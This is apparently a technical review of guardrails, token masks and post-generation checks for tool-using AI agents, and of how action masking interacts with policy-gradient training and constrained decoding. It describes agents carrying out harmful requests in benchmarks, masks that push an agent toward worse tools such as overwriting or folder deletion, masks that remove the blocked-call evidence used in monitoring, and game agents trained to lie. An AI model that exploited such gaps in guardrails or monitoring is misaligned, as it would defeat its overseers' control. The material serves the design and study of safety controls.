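In 2025 and 2026, several research groups turned organisations' policies into restrictions on agents. These policies often concern the sequence of events. For example, a shop's assistant may look up an order only after confirming who the customer is. The set of safe calls then depends on the agent's earlier calls as well as on the shop's database.

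*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules during generation. One rule for the shop allows a call to `get_order_details` only if the agent has already called `find_user_id_by_email`, the search found a user, and that user owns the order. Developers write the rules in a small formal language that can also refer to values in the shop's database.

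The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments under an ordinary grammar. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the history and translates the history and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If so, the harness runs the call. If not, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the tool's name, and the model samples again with a penalty on the rejected choice. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C returns an error message instead of a call. Because the model does write forbidden calls, this is strictly a check inside the decoder rather than a mask, but Kamath and colleagues prove that every call that reaches the harness is consistent with the rules.

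The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Without a guardrail, an agent running on Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 37.7 per cent of the 115 retail tasks and completed 25.5 per cent while following it. With Agent-C, these figures rose to 100 and 53.3 per cent. The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which simulated users asked for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of these without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C.

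The perfect compliance scores follow almost directly from the method, because Agent-C enforces a formal version of the same policies that the test measures. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence, since a system could reach 100 per cent compliance by blocking nearly everything. But on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed fewer tasks (35.8 per cent) than the rule-based guardrail AgentSpec (38.7 per cent).

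The guarantee depends on how accurately the policy is translated into rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for the retail tasks from the shop's policy, a smaller agent on Qwen3-8B performed exactly as well as with rules written by the researchers. This result is encouraging but covers a single policy. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models to draft rules and test them against example cases, and points out that agreement between the rules and the cases doesn't prove the rules are complete. A language model in this system also interprets tool outputs that arrive as ordinary text, so the shield may act on a misreading of the state.

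### A mask or a refusal?

MENTOR can deliver the same policy as a mask or as a check after generation, so the two can be compared. One of its examples is a business travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything. MENTOR builds a game from the manual, like the one for the water tank, and marks which tools are unsafe at each point and which would bring the task closer to completion.

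In one version, MENTOR checks each finished call. If it blocks a booking, the agent receives a message that quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance first. In the other version, MENTOR changes token probabilities while the model writes. It raises the probability of tokens that lead to a useful tool, and sets a token's probability to zero only if every tool name that could still follow is unsafe. The tokens shared by `book_flight` and `book_train` therefore remain available if either tool is safe.

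Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. On 51 banking tasks from the benchmark AgentOrca, the results were:

| Model | No shield | Refusal message | Token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The message was also better for every model on 39 healthcare tasks, although for Qwen3.6 the gap in both sets was within the margin of error. Anand and colleagues conclude that messages suit stronger models, which can act on the feedback, and that masks help weaker ones. On another benchmark, MANTRA, the mask raised Llama 3.1's scores from roughly 5–20 per cent to 30–60 per cent, while messages sometimes failed to help. But on the banking tasks the message helped Llama 3.1 far more than the mask did, which doesn't fit this explanation.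 The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of masking, since MENTOR raises some probabilities at the same time and still returns advice after each call.

MENTOR still needs a check after generation because its mask restricts each argument separately. The travel manual permits business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available, so a destination and a travel class may each be acceptable alone but break the rule together. The check covers the complete call and can also use slower tools, such as a database or another language model. For a rule about a single field with a fixed list of values, a mask and a check are equally reliable if both work as intended.

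Masks waste fewer tokens than checks, which reject a call only after the model has written all of it, so that the model has to try again. Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C with Qwen3-8B in two modes. After a violation, one mode went back to the tool's name, and the other sent the whole prompt to the model again, as developers must do with commercial models that don't reveal all their token probabilities. On retail tasks, the agent discarded an average of 18 tokens per step when it went back and 257 when it started over. It also completed more tasks when it went back, 42.1 per cent compared with 36.5 per cent. The agent followed the policy every time in both modes.

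A refusal, unlike a mask, gives the model information. Ji recommends leaving failed actions in the agent's context because the model is then less likely to repeat them. But a refusal without advice can still leave the agent stuck. In MENTOR's tests, agents under other guardrails often proposed the same blocked call repeatedly. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a complete plan and verifying it against the rules before the first tool call. When the system later blocks an action, the agent can use the verified plan to continue. Soteria achieved 1.7 times the average task success of the best competing systems without breaking any policy. A mask prevents the agent from repeating a forbidden call, but the model receives no explanation and continues with whatever the mask allows.

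Finally, a check leaves every blocked call in the rollout, where developers can count these calls and notice if they become more frequent. OpenAI's later review of a training run relied on attempts recorded in this way. A mask prevents the attempt itself, so developers who rely on masks alone lose this warning unless they log the probabilities that the full policy gave to the forbidden tokens.

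## Is the policy gradient still correct when invalid actions are masked?

The policy gradient is still correct under a mask if the trainer computes it from the masked policy and the mask does not depend on the model's parameters. It is then the exact gradient of the masked policy's expected reward. This result does not extend to the unmasked policy, which the model follows if a developer removes the mask after training.

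### Why a mask might break the theory

The policy gradient theorem applies when an agent draws its actions from the policy that the update changes. A mask appears to violate this condition, because the network computes one distribution and the agent draws from another. According to Huang and Ontañón, earlier papers on agents for StarCraft II and Dota 2 used masks anyway, but usually described them in only a few sentences and never justified them in theory.

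If masking had made the policy gradient incorrect, the error could have wasted a lot of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, trained for 44 days on 3,072 TPU cores and 50,400 CPU cores, according to *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021).

Outside games, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) had already derived a policy gradient for problems where the set of available actions changes at random, such as routing vehicles when some roads are closed, in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*. Their result covers masks as a special case and shows more clearly than the later proof what a mask may depend on.

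### The four-action example

Huang and Ontañón show how a mask changes the gradient in a toy problem with four equal logits and a reward that is always +1. The gradient on the drawn action's logit is one minus that action's probability. On every other logit, it is minus that logit's action probability. If the agent draws the first action, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] without a mask and [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33] with a mask that forbids the third action.

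The third entry of the gradient is exactly zero because the mask overwrites the third logit with a constant. The network's score for the illegal action doesn't affect the output, so it contributes nothing to the update.

The trainer could also draw the action under the mask but compute the gradient from the full policy. If it drew the first action, this would give [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] again, although the agent could never have chosen the third action. The difference is clearer after averaging over the three legal draws, each of which has a probability of one third:

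| Gradient on the logit of | action 1 | action 2 | action 3 (illegal) | action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked policy, action 1 drawn | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Masked policy, average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full policy, action 1 drawn | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Full policy, average | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 0.08 |

All legal actions earn the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn, and the masked gradient is zero on average. The full-policy gradient always pushes the illegal action down, even though the agent has never tried it. If the reward were always −1, the full-policy gradient would push the illegal action up instead.

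### The proof

Huang and Ontañón write the mask as a function that acts on each logit before the softmax:

$$\text{mask}(l(s))_i = \begin{cases} l_i & \text{if action } i \text{ is valid in } s \\ M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *M* is a huge negative number. In any given state, the function either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable. The softmax and the network are differentiable too, so the masked policy as a whole is differentiable in the parameters θ. The policy gradient theorem asks no more than this of a policy. Since the agent draws its actions from the masked policy π′, the gradient of its expected return *J* is

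$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi'_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi'_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi'_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

where τ is a rollout and $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow step *t*, with later rewards discounted.

The proof treats the mask as the last layer of the policy network. The agent then samples from exactly the policy that the trainer updates, so there is no violation. Developers therefore need to apply the mask both before sampling and before computing the log-probabilities for the update. The widely used library SB3-Contrib implements this method as *Maskable PPO*.

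The same reasoning applies to each token in constrained decoding. An engine such as XGrammar determines the allowed tokens from the schema and the text so far, without using the model's parameters. A trainer that computes log-probabilities from the masked logits therefore gets the exact policy gradient of the constrained model.

### What a mask may depend on

Chandak and colleagues let φ(*s*, α) stand for the probability that the set of actions α is available in state *s*. Their gradient is

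$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t,s} \gamma^t\, P_\theta(s_t = s) \sum_{\alpha} \varphi(s,\alpha) \sum_{a \in \alpha} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s, \alpha)\; q_\theta(s,a)$$

The discount γ gives later rewards less weight, $P_\theta(s_t = s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state *s* at step *t*, and $q_\theta(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. The derivative applies only to the policy and not to the availability φ, because the parameters do not affect which actions are available in a given state. If they did, the product rule would add a second term containing the derivative of φ, and a standard trainer would leave it out.

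The mask may be random. In the earlier example of an agent that cleans up log files, the set of files that are safe to delete can change depending on which programs are running. To compute the masked probabilities, the trainer needs only the set that applied at each step, not how often each set occurs.

A mask does depend on the parameters if software builds it from the model's own output. Top-p sampling is a common example. It keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9. An update can push a token out of this set, which makes its probability jump to zero. The masked gradient is computed as if the set were fixed, so it leaves out this jump. A safety filter that learns alongside the agent and shares its parameters would cause a similar problem.

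Chandak and colleagues also prove that learning converges if the objective is smooth enough and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The gradient then goes to zero with probability one, so the agent settles where no small change to its parameters would improve its return. The proof covers the plain policy gradient algorithm and does not carry over directly to PPO and GRPO, which modify the objective by clipping.

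### What the proof leaves open

The four-action example shows why we learn little about the full policy from knowing that the masked gradient is correct. The illegal action starts with a full-policy probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent samples the first action and the trainer takes one gradient step on the logits, with a step size of 1. With the masked gradient, the illegal action's probability falls to 0.23 whether the reward was +1 or −1. With the full-policy gradient, it falls to 0.17 after a reward of +1 and rises to 0.30 after a reward of −1.

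In this example, each logit is a separate parameter. In a neural network, the logits share most of their parameters, so an update to the valid actions' logits can also change an invalid action's logit. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) calls logit masking "gradient-free" because no gradient flows through an invalid action's logit, but the network still changes at every step where the agent has more than one valid action.

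The proof also treats the mask as given. A correct gradient leads towards a good policy among those the mask permits, and the mask may forbid the best one. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, used masks to steer agents towards rules of thumb in scheduling a car paint shop, limiting peak electricity loads and managing stock. A typical mask allows only actions close to the one the rule gives. In the paint shop, agents with such masks learned much better policies than agents without them. The agent that managed electricity loads never learned the task without a mask. But Stappert and colleagues also found that overly restrictive masks can lead to worse results, and further training under the same mask cannot repair this.

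They also use masks to force an action that they can prove is optimal, by forbidding all the others. The forced action then has a masked probability of 1 whatever the parameters are, so its log probability is always 0 and the masked gradient at that step is zero. The gradient is also zero for forced tokens in a tool call.

The proof does not explain why agents that train without masks do so badly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain this.

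### Four ways to handle invalid actions in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón also compared the two gradients in µRTS, the strategy game they had used to test penalties. The agent earns a point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps.

Each action consists of eight choices, including which unit to command, what it should do, in which direction, and which unit to attack. On the largest map, these choices allow about three billion combinations, so the network scores each choice separately, which requires only 1,188 logits. The log-probability of an action is the sum over its eight choices. The mask applied to only two of them, the unit to command and the target to attack, so the agent could still order a worker to walk into a wall.

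All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds for each condition. One group sampled under the mask and used the masked gradient. A second group sampled under the same mask but used the full-policy gradient, which Huang and Ontañón call naive invalid action masking. A third group had no mask and paid a penalty for invalid actions. For the last condition, the researchers took agents trained with the masked gradient and tested them without the mask. The table gives the average return over the last ten games. The percentages show how much of the training the agents needed before their average return passed 40.

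| Map | Masked gradient | Full-policy gradient | Penalty of 0.01, no mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 (8.67%) | 59.61 (11.74%) | 40.00 (14.32%) | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 40.00 (11.13%) | 40.00 (13.97%) | 0.50 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 40.00 (11.47%) | 40.00 (30.59%) | 1.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 40.00 (18.38%) | 38.50 (49.14%) | 0.50 | 17.37 |

Agents with the masked gradient took about twice as long to solve the largest map as the smallest, although the largest had 36 times as many units and targets to choose from. They found their first reward within 250 to 400 steps on every map.

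The penalised agents on larger maps probably failed because rewards after the first were too rare to learn from. Finding the first reward was not the problem, since it took them at most about 17,000 steps. When invalid actions carried no penalty, agents on the largest map commanded an invalid unit about 198 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

On the smallest map, agents trained with the full-policy gradient learned to cross to the far side and harvest extra resources, which explains their return of almost 60. Huang and Ontañón's figures show an advantage only on this map, although they write that the method did best on almost all maps. On the two mid-sized maps it tied with the masked gradient, and on the largest it scored slightly lower and took more than two and a half times as long.

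Updates with the full-policy gradient were also much less stable. Huang and Ontañón measured how far each update moved the policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It was far higher than in any other condition, and they warn that such large jumps could hurt performance on harder tasks.

Much of this is probably because the full policy starts with so little probability on valid actions. On the largest map, usually only two of 576 possible units are valid, so an untrained full policy gives them a combined probability of about 0.0035. The masked gradient only shifts probability between those two units. The full-policy gradient moves probability from invalid units to valid ones whenever an action does better than expected, and nearly all of the full policy's probability starts on invalid units.

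Without their masks, the trained agents played much worse, scoring between 17 and 34, because they chose invalid units about 64 times per game on the smallest map and 165 times on the 16×16 map. They still beat the penalised agents on the three larger maps. But on the smallest map, an agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40, so agents learned the rules better there from a well-chosen penalty than from a mask that was later removed.

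### How the two gradients differ

Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact difference between the masked and the full-policy gradient. Their derivation starts from the fact that overwriting logits gives the same result as setting the forbidden probabilities to zero and dividing the rest by the allowed mass Z. For an allowed action, this means

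$$\log \pi'(a \mid s) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log Z(s)$$

where π is the full policy. All probabilities sum to one, so Z can rise only as much as the total probability of the forbidden actions falls. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{Z(s)} \sum_{b\ \text{forbidden}} \nabla_\theta \pi(b \mid s)$$

In the four-action example, the last term is [−0.08, −0.08, 0.25, −0.08]. Adding it to the full-policy gradient of [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] gives the masked gradient of [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

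Multiplying this equation by the advantage, as a training update does, and rearranging it shows that the full-policy gradient equals the masked gradient plus a term that changes the total probability of the forbidden actions. Hou and colleagues interpret this as a composite objective, which maximises the masked policy's reward while reducing the total probability of forbidden actions. They conclude that the full-policy gradient is a valid gradient and that using it does not cause instability.

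This conclusion is too strong. In an ordinary composite objective, a fixed weight balances the two goals. Here the weight is the advantage divided by Z, which changes with every sample and can be negative. If a legal action turns out worse than expected, the update raises the probability of the forbidden ones. A constant positive weight would discourage forbidden actions reliably.

The push can also cancel out. The last term in the equation depends on the state but not on which allowed action the agent drew, so averaging over the possible draws multiplies the term by the average advantage in that state. If the advantages are exact, that average is zero by definition, so in the first update on a new batch the two gradients are equal on average and differ only in their noise.

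In practice, advantages are estimates. Huang and Ontañón used a learned estimator and normalised its output over a whole batch, not for each state. GRPO uses a single group average as the baseline for every token in a rollout, so the advantages at a given token need not average to zero. What a language model learns about forbidden actions from a full-policy gradient therefore depends on the baseline.

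### Training the full policy from masked samples

Hou and colleagues also propose a method that aims directly at the full policy. The agent samples under the mask, and the trainer corrects for this with an importance ratio that has the full policy on top and the old masked policy below:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi'_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

At the start of each update, this ratio equals Z. If Z is 0.75 and PPO clips at 0.8 and 1.2, actions with negative advantages contribute no policy gradient, because their ratio is already below 0.8. Actions with positive advantages contribute one until their ratio passes 1.2. Early in training, the method therefore mostly raises the full policy's probability of successful legal actions. Hou and colleagues observed that the full and masked policies started far apart and grew closer during training, as one would expect.

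The unclipped form of the gradient is presented as unbiased, but importance sampling can correct only for actions that the sampler might draw. The agent never draws a forbidden action, so reweighting its samples cannot estimate that action's value. In effect, the method assumes that every forbidden action has zero advantage, which would seriously understate the danger of a command that wipes a disk.

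Hou and colleagues repeated the µRTS experiment with 1,000,000 steps, twice as many as before, again with four seeds. Several results changed:

- The masked gradient solved all four maps fastest, within 3 to 7 per cent of the training. But its average return later settled around 34, while the other two masked methods reached almost 40.
- The full-policy gradient did best on the largest map, with a return of 37.2, and kept about 30 when the researchers removed the mask.
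- The method with the importance ratio did best without the mask.
- Agents from the masked gradient earned almost nothing once the mask was gone, except for a little on the smallest map.
- A penalty of 0.01 earned more than 30 on both the 4×4 and the 10×10 map.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which agents kept a return of about 17 on the largest map after losing their masks. The failure of penalties on the 10×10 map also seems to have been partly due to training time. Each experiment used one game and four seeds, so neither is enough to establish which gradient leads to better play. But in both experiments, sampling under a mask found rewards quickly on maps of every size, and agents trained with the masked gradient depended on their masks.

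### Masking the arguments as well as the action

Huang and colleagues trained PPO agents on the complete strategy game, of which harvesting is only a small part, for 300 million steps on a 16×16 map. A single unit had about 50 million possible actions, most of them invalid.

In one version, the agent first chose a unit, with unavailable units masked out. The game then returned a second mask that allowed only the actions and parameters legal for that unit. The proof still holds because the chosen unit is part of the state when the agent makes its next choice. A tool schema works in much the same way when the chosen tool determines which arguments are allowed.

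Huang and colleagues compared this full mask with a partial mask that covered only the type of action, such as moving or attacking, and not its parameters. The partial mask had little effect, while the full mask improved the agents considerably. After further changes to the opponents and the network, the best agent trained for about 60 hours on one graphics processor and won 91 per cent of its games against a pool of rival programs.

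Similarly, a language model can be restricted in only the tool names it writes or in the arguments too. The game result suggests that restricting the arguments provides most of the benefit for learning. But a pretrained language model already writes mostly sensible calls, so it would probably gain less.

### Continuous actions

A robot's motor commands are continuous, so a mask has to restrict them to a region instead of a list of allowed actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces three such masks and derives the policy gradient for each.

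The ray mask moves every action towards the centre of the allowed region until it fits inside. Each original action corresponds to exactly one allowed action, whatever the policy's parameters, so the masked and full-policy gradients are identical. A token mask lacks this property because it deletes options instead of moving them. The generator mask lets the agent choose in a simpler space and maps the choice into the allowed region with a linear function.

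The distributional mask is the direct counterpart of a token mask. It sets the probability density outside the allowed region to zero and divides the rest by the allowed mass, Z. Its exact gradient is again the full-policy gradient minus the gradient of log Z. But Z is now an integral over an irregular region, and its gradient was intractable, so Stolz and colleagues treated Z as a constant and in effect used the full-policy gradient.

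They compared the masks with ordinary PPO and with a method that replaced forbidden actions by random allowed ones. In one of their tasks, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The average returns over ten seeds were:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| PPO without a mask | −71.03 |
| Replacement | −60.21 |
| Ray mask | −20.45 |
| Distributional mask | −13.66 |
| Generator mask | 18.60 |

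The distributional mask converged slightly worse than the others overall. Stolz and colleagues suggest that the missing gradient of log Z may be the reason, since the agent sampled from one policy and updated another.

A year later, some of the same researchers tested this suspicion in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025). They approximated the allowed region with boxes, for which Z is easy to compute and differentiate. They conclude that updating with the unmasked distribution severely degrades performance, and report significant improvements on three benchmarks when they estimated the masked quantities accurately. They also adapted the method to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience.

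This finding does not show the effect of log Z alone, because the earlier method also used the full policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that PPO rewards to encourage exploration. Errors in the entropy do not cancel out on average. Neither approximation is necessary for a language model, because its vocabulary is finite. Z is a sum over the allowed tokens, and the softmax over the masked logits gives both the log-probabilities and the entropy exactly.

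### Value-based methods

Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, have no policy to differentiate. Q-learning estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, known as its Q-value, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a mask, the agent chooses only among allowed actions, and the update, which looks ahead to the best action in the next state, takes the maximum only over the actions allowed there. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* that Q-learning remains sound when the available actions vary at random.

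This guarantee can fail when the values are approximate. Chandak and colleagues construct an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, one leading to each state. Every reward is zero, so every correct value is zero. Each action has one weight for estimating its value, and the estimate in the right-hand state is twice that weight. The weights start at −2 for going left and −5 for going right.

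Suppose the agent moves right and then can't go left. The masked update has to look ahead to going right again, which has a value of −10. It lowers the weight from −5 towards −10, which lowers the next target too, so the weight falls without limit. An update that ignored the mask would look ahead to going left, with a value of −4, and would stop there, which is also wrong but stable. The example requires the trainer to repeat a single transition many times, and ordinary Q-learning can diverge in similar cases. Still, policy gradients avoid the problem, and Chandak and colleagues recommend them partly for this reason.

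*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) applies a mask to rewards instead of actions. The paper trained agents to play Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards. The agents learned separate values for winning, lying, challenging other players and baiting them into false challenges. A vector of weights, the strategy mask, determined how much each value counted in a decision. Setting the weight for lying to zero removed the incentive to lie, and a negative weight punished lies. Changing these weights after training made the agents lie less while still playing effectively.

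A strategy mask does not offer the kind of guarantee that an action mask does, because the agent can still lie if lying helps it win. Keane and colleagues prove that with finite numbers of states and actions, the weighted sum of the values converges to the optimum for the chosen weights. The theorem does not cover the individual values that the mask sets to zero, which a developer would rely on when changing the weights later.

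## What does masking do to the probabilities of the tool calls that remain?

Masking makes the permitted actions more likely by dividing their probabilities by Z, the total probability the full policy assigned to them. The increase is therefore largest where Z is smallest. Forbidding one tool call makes others more frequent, so the agent spends part of its training on calls it would otherwise rarely have tried.

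### A ban on one tool raises the others

Suppose Ana's agent has to free some disk space and is about to write the name of a tool. The full policy gives `delete_file` a probability of 0.90, `overwrite_file` 0.06 and `ask_user` 0.04. Ana's mask forbids `delete_file`. The other two probabilities add up to 0.10, so renormalizing multiplies each by ten, which raises `overwrite_file` to 0.60 and `ask_user` to 0.40.

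The ratio between these two tools is still three to two. Without the mask, the difference between 0.06 and 0.04 hardly affected what the agent did, but with the mask it makes overwriting the agent's usual choice.

Whether the mask has made Ana's files safer depends on how overwriting compares with deleting. If the two are equally bad, the probability of losing a file has fallen from 0.96 to 0.60. But if the harness moves deleted files to a recycle bin and overwritten files can't be recovered, the probability of a permanent loss has risen from 0.06 to 0.60. Anyone who writes a mask therefore needs to check which actions will receive the probability it removes. Ana could forbid `overwrite_file` as well, which would leave only `ask_user`.

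The shift also changes what the agent learns from. Of 1,000 rollouts that reach this step, about 600 now overwrite a file, compared with 60 before. If overwriting frees the space and the scoring procedure checks only whether space was freed, training reinforces overwriting.

A low Z means the model put most of its probability on calls the mask forbids, so Ana's harness could hand the decision to a person whenever Z falls below some threshold. But that rule would make the mask depend on the model's own parameters, as top-p sampling does, and the masked gradient would no longer be exact.

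### Valid token by token or valid as a whole

A token mask permits a token if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token, however unlikely that output is. Conditioning on validity means drawing complete outputs from the full policy and keeping only the valid ones. The two procedures permit the same outputs but give them different probabilities.

Let $x_{<t}$ be the text before step *t* and $x_{\le t}$ the text including the token at that step. Token masking samples from

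$$\pi'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}[x_{\le t} \text{ can still become valid}]}{Z(x_{<t})}$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Conditioning gives a complete output *x* the probability

$$\pi(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{\pi(x)\;\mathbb{1}[x \text{ valid}]}{\sum_{x'} \pi(x')\;\mathbb{1}[x' \text{ valid}]}$$

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, rewrite the conditional distribution as a choice between next tokens:

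$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{valid}) \propto \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; c(x_{\le t})$$

The factor *c* is the probability that the full policy would reach a valid output if it continued from $x_{\le t}$ without a mask. Park and colleagues call it the expected future grammaticality. Token masking in effect rounds *c* up to 1 whenever it is above zero.

Masking can give very different probabilities from conditioning the policy on producing a valid output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the unmasked policy finishes with a valid output 1 per cent of the time after A and 90 per cent of the time after B. The mask permits both tokens because both can lead to a valid output, so the sampler picks A 60 per cent of the time. Conditioning weights A at 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and B at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which gives A a probability of only 1.6 per cent.

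Tool names can produce the same trap when they share their first token. Suppose Ana's agent also has a `delete_folder` tool, to which the full policy gives a probability of 0.01, and that `overwrite_file` has 0.05. Ana again forbids only `delete_file`:

| Tool | Full policy | Token mask | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_file` | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| `delete_folder` | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| `overwrite_file` | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
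| `ask_user` | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

A mask that forbids deleting a single file still has to permit the token `delete`, because `delete_folder` begins with it. The agent writes `delete` 91 per cent of the time, and the mask then forces `_folder`, so the agent deletes whole folders instead. MENTOR's mask treats shared tokens in the same way and could have the same problem. Naming tools by group, as Manus does, avoids it if the mask always permits or forbids a whole group.

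The token mask also makes the best alternative, `ask_user`, harder to learn. GRPO can reinforce `ask_user` directly only in groups where at least one rollout uses it. With eight rollouts per group, 72 per cent of groups would contain no such rollout under the token mask, compared with 1.7 per cent under conditioning.

Park and colleagues observed the distortion in Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for binary strings ending in 1, it complied about 90 per cent of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts `00000` and every five-digit string that starts with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced four more zeros. Only 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for a model with no preference between the digits. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so `00000` should have a probability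 of 1/17, but token masking gives it 1/2.

Token masking gives a valid output its full-policy probability divided by the product, over all its steps, of Z, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Conditioning the full policy on validity instead divides every valid output's probability by the same constant. Masking therefore raises an output's probability most when the output passes through steps where the model's likely tokens were forbidden. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that is likely to begin a phrase with "great" or "huge". The grammar permits neither word, so the model chooses "real" and produces "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed "major success", which was correct.

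Conditioning can remove the distortion from deciding token by token, but it does not solve Ana's original problem. With only three tools, discarding every `delete_file` call and drawing again also produces `overwrite_file` 60 per cent of the time, provided that the remaining calls are equally likely to be completed correctly, so Ana still has to decide whether overwriting is acceptable.

### Ways to correct the sampling

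Rejection sampling draws whole outputs from the full policy until one is valid. This gives exact samples from the conditional distribution but can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of 500 test scripts that Llama 3.1 8B generated for the SQLite database satisfied the grammar.

A tool name is much shorter than a test script. With an allowed mass of 0.10, Ana's agent would need ten draws on average to get a permitted name, and each draw is only a few tokens long. The software could also compute the full policy's probability for every permitted name and draw from those. Avoiding the problem with `delete_folder` therefore takes little compute when the list of tools is short. Arguments are harder because a schema usually permits too many to list.

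Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns the factor *c* from earlier samples. It starts with a value of 1 for every permitted prefix, so its first sample is an ordinary masked one. It then works backwards through that sample, setting *c* to zero for the tokens that the mask removed and recomputing the value of each earlier prefix. After it samples `00000`, for example, the value for an initial 0 drops close to zero, which makes that digit much less likely in the next sample. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the samples accumulate.

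ASAp can converge slowly. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes it as a form of sampling without replacement, in which it must discover each invalid output before excluding it. The number of invalid outputs can grow exponentially with length. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the conditional distribution than plain masked samples. In reinforcement learning, every update also changes the full policy, so estimates of *c* from earlier rollouts go out of date.

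Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with a masked sample and revise it repeatedly. In each round, their algorithm keeps the beginning of the current output, writes a new ending under the mask and randomly accepts or rejects the result. The probability of acceptance depends on how likely the two versions are under the full policy and how likely masked sampling is to produce each from the other. Every version is valid, and the distribution approaches the conditional one as the rounds continue. In their experiments, programs that search software for bugs covered more of the tested code when they started from these outputs than when they started from outputs of plain masking or ASAp.

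Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distribution while the model is writing. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that keeps several partial outputs, called particles. At each step, the algorithm extends every particle by one token under the mask and gives it a weight. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so some are dropped and others are copied. When the weight is the ratio of the token's probability under the full policy to its probability under the masked policy, it equals Z.

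With 100 particles in Ana's four-tool example, about 91 begin with `delete`, 5 with `overwrite` and 4 with `ask`. At the next step, the mask forbids `_file`, so each of the 91 gets a weight of 0.011, while the others keep a weight of 1. After the draw, about 10 particles lead to `delete_folder`, 50 to `overwrite_file` and 40 to `ask_user`, which matches the conditional distribution.

Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which Lipkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, draws a token from the full policy and tests only that token instead of the whole vocabulary. If the token breaks the constraint, the algorithm removes it and draws again. The accepted token follows the same distribution as under masking, and the rejections provide an estimate of Z that can serve as a particle's weight.

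These methods need many particles if the mask often leads them into dead ends, so Dang and colleagues improve the step that proposes the next token. Their simpler method permits a token only if the output can still become valid within the remaining token budget. An ordinary mask lacks this check, so a model could keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. Their second method also estimates how likely a valid ending is. Calculating this exactly is intractable for the language model, so the method does the calculation on a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences, trained to imitate the language model.

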